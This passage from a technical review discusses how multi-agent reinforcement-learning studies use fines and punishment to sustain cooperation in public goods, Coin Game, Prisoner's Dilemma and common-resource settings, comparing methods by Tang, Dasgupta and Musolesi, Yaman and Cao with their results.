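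An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely (0.2 with five possible actions). Tang and colleagues freeze the predictor before training the policies, so it can't drift as the unfrozen classifier did in the Classifier Norm Model.

Nobody has to tell the agents which acts are wrong, but each agent judges others only by its own losses. The published objective also uses only the reward from the same step. That works in the Coin Game, where an agent loses 2 points as soon as its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. It would not work in Harvest, because eating the last apple of a patch doesn't lower anyone else's reward on that step. Simply counting later rewards would make the agent treat even sustainable harvesting as harmful, because every apple a rival eats leaves fewer for the agent.

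### Fitting the fine to the offence

If an act counts as defection, the formula gives it a weight

w = σ(a) / (largest σ of any available action)

The punisher loses w · c and the target loses w · δ. Tang and colleagues set c equal to δ in their main experiments, so both lose the same amount. In Harvest, by comparison, the shooter loses 1 point for a hit and the target loses 50.

They tested the weights in a public goods game, the kind of common-pot game that Fehr and Schmidt analysed. A player that contributed nothing got a weight of 1, players that contributed 0.1 and 0.2 got 0.79 and 0.70, and a player that contributed fully got 0. So the fines followed the size of the offence fairly closely.

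However, the scale is relative to the worst act available. In a hunting game with two especially harmful ways of hunting hares, ordinary hare hunting had a weight of 0.36. Without those two options, it would get the full weight of 1 if it were then the most harmful act, even though it would do no more damage than before.

### Giving up on stubborn opponents

The agent also keeps track of whether punishment is working. It divides time into windows of equal length and measures how often the other agent defects in each. A window counts as a failure if defection was at least as frequent as in the previous window, or close to its long-run average, unless it was already rare. The probability of punishing a defection is

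p = 1 − (share of past windows that were failures)

The calculation omits the first window and counts the second as a success by default. Perc and Szolnoki (2012) had earlier studied an evolutionary model in which players adjust their punishment according to the success of cooperation. They found that this could deter defectors while lowering the population's payoffs very little.

Against an agent that always defects, the APC formula gives a probability of punishing of 1 in the first three windows, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This probability averages 0.47 over ten windows, so the punisher loses a little less than half the reward it would lose if it punished every time.

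However, an agent can eventually gain under this formula if it persists in keeping its contribution. In the five-player public goods game described below, keeping the contribution gains an agent 0.4 points per round. If each of the other four agents fines it 0.7 points with probability p, it loses 2.8p points per round on average. Keeping the contribution therefore gives a net gain once p falls below 1/7, which happens in the tenth window, but the agent would need about 45 windows for its total gains to exceed its earlier losses. A learner that adjusts to its recent rewards would probably start contributing long before that, but an agent with a fixed policy or a patient owner might not.

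The test of success is also crude, because the formula counts a drop in defection as a success even when the cause is other agents' fines or a depleted resource.

### The size of fine that makes contributing pay

Tang and colleagues derive a condition for the public goods game. Each of n players can contribute an endowment e, and the pot is multiplied by m and divided equally. If an agent contributes, its own contribution brings it back em/n but costs it e. If it doesn't, each of the others fines it δ. The advantage of contributing is therefore

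em/n − e + (n − 1)δ

With 5 players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, this is 0.6 − 1 + 4δ, which is positive when δ is above 0.1.

The cost of punishing doesn't appear in the condition because an agent has to fine defectors whether or not it contributes, so the cost is the same either way.

The measured thresholds were higher, and the cost did matter. Tang and colleagues varied both numbers in steps of 0.1, with costs of up to 1.4:

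| Fine δ | Cost of punishing c | Did all agents contribute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.4 | No |
| 0.3 or more | 0 to 1.4 | Yes |

They describe these results as highly consistent with the theory and suggest that a high cost makes learning harder when the fine is a weak deterrent. This is plausible because, at a cost of 1.4, an agent facing four defectors loses 5.6 points in a round, while its own choice changes its reward by only 0.4 when the fine is 0.2. Swings caused by other agents' behaviour can therefore hide the benefit of contributing.

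The falling probability of punishment may make this worse. The derivation assumes that agents punish every defection. If they punish with probability p, the fine has to exceed 0.1/p, so a fine of 0.2 works only while p is above one half. If agents are slow to learn, the formula may reduce punishment before they respond to it.

### Results in four larger games

Tang and colleagues tested APC in the Coin Game and three others:

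- In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives each of four agents 6 points but costs the agent that clears it 4. It gains 2 points, but it would gain 6 if another agent did the work.
- In the stag hunt, at least two of four agents have to hunt together to get 10 shared points. Any agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point.
- In Foraging, 12 agents collect common berries worth 3 points. Some of the agents can also pick forbidden berries worth 4, but doing so permanently reduces the value of the common berries to 1.

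The table shows the collective reward with the full method, with an untrained random network in place of the predictor, and with the punishment probability fixed at 1. These figures exclude all fines and punishment costs.

| Game | Full method | Random predictor | Fixed probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
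| Foraging | 439 | 61 | 439 |

The predictor is essential, because agents with a random predictor punish just as automatically but without targeting the acts that do harm. In the Coin Game, they score what two agents would get by taking every coin regardless of colour. Half the coins would gain the group 1 point and half would lose it 1, so the gains and losses would cancel out.

The adaptive probability, by contrast, made no visible difference compared with fixing the probability at 1, because there is little left to punish once agents have learned to avoid fines. The score also leaves out the cost that the adaptive probability is meant to reduce, so it couldn't show any reduction.

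Tests against opponents with fixed behaviour provide better evidence. Against a constant defector, agents with the full method gradually punished less often, while agents with a fixed probability kept punishing at a high rate. This shows that the formula reduces punishment as intended, but Tang and colleagues don't report how much reward it saved or how much more the defector took as a result.

Of these games, Foraging is the most like one with a depletable resource, because picking a forbidden berry makes everyone's later harvests worth less. But Tang and colleagues describe the common berries as losing value as soon as an agent picks a forbidden one, so an agent eating at that moment can notice the loss. In the poisonous-berry game, the loss came 100 steps later, so a predictor trained on same-step rewards would have nothing to learn from.

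### Free-riding removed by design

APC shows that punishment can work without a bonus for punishers, but it doesn't show that self-interested agents will choose to punish. Its agents learn only how to act in the game and can't decline to fine a defector. This design rules out second-order free-riding, in which agents leave punishment to others.

The owners of the agents would still have a reason to free-ride. In the public goods game, Tang and colleagues set the fine at 0.7 points, more than the 0.4 points an agent gains by not contributing. Two punishing agents are enough to deter all five, because each also deters the other. The other three owners could switch off the formula, and their agents would stop spending points on punishment but still benefit from the contributions. They would save the most points early in training, when defection is common.

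Agents could also start free-riding again by staying away from defectors. In the games where agents see only part of the map, they can punish only those they can see, and punishing lowers the reward their policies learn from. Tang and colleagues don't report whether any agents learned to avoid defectors.

In one of their baselines, each agent had a separate network that learned whom to punish. This network was trained to increase the whole group's reward, calculated before subtracting fines and the reward punishers give up, so punishing did not directly lower its training reward. Agents in the Coin Game still never learned to punish effectively, which suggests that the punisher's loss of reward isn't the only obstacle. Working out which punishments help is evidently hard too. APC also avoids this problem, because its predictor and formula determine which punishments help.

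### When only cooperators pay

In APC, the reward lost by punishing cancels out because defectors have to punish as well. In many situations, only cooperators punish. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, studied this case with 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, every cooperator punished its defecting neighbours with a probability of 20% and lost some reward for each one it punished. An agent could avoid this loss by defecting.

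Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated. When punishing reduced the punisher's own reward only slightly, cooperation rose smoothly as the fine increased. When it reduced that reward by 0.4, weak fines lowered cooperation almost to zero, but raising the fine from 0.62 to 0.63 made cooperation jump to a high level. Near such thresholds, populations with identical settings could end up with either high or low cooperation.

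Punishment protects established clusters of cooperators but makes it harder for new ones to form, because it reduces the gain from defecting among cooperators and increases it among defectors. Without punishment, an agent gains 0.4 points per round by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. With a fine of 0.6 for defectors and a cost of 0.4 for punishers, it gains 0.72 by defecting if all four neighbours defect, because it also avoids the cost of punishing them. If all four cooperate, it loses 0.08 by defecting.

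### Can a good reputation replace the bonus?

Agents might give up some reward to punish others if punishing earned them a good reputation and, with it, better partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) tested this idea in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, using agents that could choose whether to punish. Groups of five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Each agent used separate neural networks to choose a partner, to play and to decide whether to punish.

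After each round, agents could use direct punishment, third-party punishment, or both. In direct punishment, each player decided whether to punish its partner. In third-party punishment, agents that had not played each decided whether to punish one of the players. Some groups also had partner selection, in which every agent chose a partner at the start of an episode after seeing everyone's reputation. A chosen agent couldn't refuse, so popular agents played more games.

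Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. The table shows the effects of punishing, under a scheme that leaves justified punishment costly and one that makes it profitable:

| Target | Punisher's reward, costly scheme | Punisher's reward, profitable scheme | Target's reward | Punisher's reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defector | −3 | +2 | −3 | +2 |
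| Cooperator | −10 | −10 | −3 | −3 |

Under the costly scheme, no group learned to punish and every group ended in defection, even with partner selection. Under the profitable scheme, all six combinations of punishment and partner selection led to cooperation. Changing the punisher's net reward from −3 to +2 therefore decided the outcome, and reputation didn't offset the punisher's loss under the costly scheme.

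Delayed benefits may help explain this failure. Punishing lowers an agent's reward immediately, but a better reputation can bring it more games only from the next episode on. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, a benefit ten rounds later has about a third of its undiscounted value. Extra games also bring less reward when most partners defect, which is when punishment is most needed. An agent could also keep a good reputation without cooperating, since defecting and then punishing a defector raises its reputation by 1 in total, as much as cooperating does.

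Dasgupta and Musolesi tried only one scheme in which punishing lowers the punisher's own reward. Reputation might make up for that loss if the loss were smaller or the benefit of being chosen were larger. Still, unlike APC, their experiment directly tests whether learners will punish at a loss to themselves.

### What the agents learned to punish

The groups with the profitable scheme differed in how much they cooperated and how much they lost through punishment. Total reward in this table includes those losses.

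| Form of punishment | Cooperation by the end | Group's total reward by the end | Were cooperators still punished? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | High, but lowest of the three | Highest | Practically never |
| Third-party | Higher | In between | Sometimes |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Sometimes |

Wrongful punishment accounts for much of the difference in reward. Punishing a defector lowers the group's total reward by 1 point, whereas punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. Groups with both forms also had twice as many opportunities to punish cooperators.

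Agents with direct punishment, which could punish only their partners, punished many cooperators at first. This discouraged cooperation, and defection remained common until about episode 350, which gave the agents many chances to learn whom to punish. An agent that punishes regardless of what its target did gains only if more than five in six targets are defectors, but an agent that takes the target's action into account can punish only defectors. Agents with direct punishment learned to do this by about episode 265. With third-party punishment, cooperation spread early, and Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that some agents therefore never saw enough defectors to learn this.

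Partner selection made cooperation higher and steadier in groups with direct punishment, but slightly slowed the groups with third-party punishment. In every group that could choose partners, agents came to choose cooperators almost every time, but they did not favour punishers in general over non-punishers.

Groups also returned to defection when agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that punishment works better when it responds to what an agent has just done rather than to its past. Stern judging does rely on the target's standing, but there a central judge applies a fixed norm, whereas these agents had to learn what a reputation meant.

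Language models that write their own rules may not consider accepting a loss to punish each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of language-model agents deliberated about rules in three environments, and none of the 30 runs produced a rule telling agents to accept a loss to punish a peer. The agents proposed penalties, but left the simulation or an overseer to impose them.

### Sanctions that redistribute reward

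A group can also spread the burden of sanctioning by requiring everyone to take part. In Yaman and colleagues' study of division of labour, agents must follow their group's table of rewards and punishments, so participation is compulsory, as in APC. But sanctions only move reward from one agent to another, so a punisher keeps what it takes and an agent that rewards another loses what it gives.

One of their games takes place in a settlement of 100 agents on a grid, each interacting with its eight neighbours. The agents can forage, hunt, clean up waste or guard against attacks. Hunting earns more points than foraging but requires several hunters nearby, and cleaning and guarding earn none. Self-interested agents all became foragers. In a version with heavy waste, simulated evolution produced a norm with two rules: hunters take 1.45 points from foragers and give 0.60 to cleaners. A cleaner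 surrounded by eight hunters then receives 4.8 points.

Their other game is set on a common pasture. Herders can graze considerately or greedily, and workers can help the grass grow back. The grass in a cell regrows unless an agent uses up all of it. Without sanctions, agents learned to graze greedily and soon exhausted the pasture.

In one successful version, greedy and considerate herders both paid considerate ones, and the pasture ended up with mostly considerate herders and a few greedy ones spread among them. In another version, some agents became workers even though workers did nothing for the grass. They helped by occupying cells that herders would otherwise have used, so the group in effect paid them for restraint.

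When the program applied a small penalty for each rule to keep norms simple, only 4 of 30 runs in one pasture setting and 7 of 30 in another found a norm that preserved the grass. Average payoffs in these settings were higher without the penalty. The penalty probably stopped the search from building norms that helped only once they had several rules.

### Fining before or after the resource runs low

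The amount of the resource left when fines begin may matter as much as who pays for them. Cao, Hua and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, studied this timing in a mathematical model with no learning agents. Members of a very large population meet in pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs depend on the state of the resource n, which runs from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (abundant). The share of cooperators x and the resource change according to

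change in x = x(1 − x) · f(x, n)

change in n = ε · n(1 − n) · [(1 + θ)x − 1]

Here f is the payoff advantage of cooperating, so whichever strategy earns more becomes more common. The parameter ε sets how fast the resource changes, and θ sets how much cooperators restore relative to what defectors destroy. With θ = 0.2, the resource recovers only while more than 83% of the population cooperates.

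Every defector is fined. In one version, the fine is proportional to the resource level n, so it is highest when the resource is abundant and zero when it is exhausted. The other version reverses this by making the fine proportional to 1 − n.

The next table applies the formulas to one of Cao and colleagues' sets of payoffs and shows where the population settles for different maximum fines. In this set, defecting against a cooperator gains 1.5 points in either state, while defecting against a defector gains 1 point in abundance and 0.5 in scarcity.

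| Maximum fine | Fines in abundance | Fines in scarcity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Everyone defects, resource exhausted | Everyone defects, resource exhausted |
| 1 | Everyone defects, resource exhausted | Half cooperate, resource exhausted |
| 1.6 | Everyone cooperates with an abundant resource, or everyone defects and exhausts it | 83% cooperate, resource at 16% |
| 3 | Same two outcomes as with 1.6 | 83% cooperate, resource at 54% |

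Fines imposed when the resource is abundant can sustain full cooperation if they exceed the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Fines imposed when the resource is scarce never sustain full cooperation, because they fade as the resource recovers and defecting becomes worthwhile again. With other payoffs, fines during scarcity make cooperation and the resource rise and fall in endless cycles.

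Cao and colleagues conclude that fining early is better than waiting until the resource has declined. But even many fines can't rescue a resource that is already nearly exhausted, and a good outcome requires a favourable start. In one of their examples, a population that began with 90% cooperators and the resource at 70% reached full cooperation, while one that began with 35% cooperators and the resource at 30% collapsed.

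The model compares only these two schedules. With the payoffs in the table, a constant fine above 1.5 would make cooperating the better choice in every state, and the resource would recover from any level above zero. The timing of fines therefore matters mainly when a group can't fine defectors all the time.

Nobody in the model gives up anything to impose the fines, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would impose them early. Self-interest can discourage early punishment, as it did for the 2017 Harvest agents, which first learned to use their time-out beam when apples were scarce.
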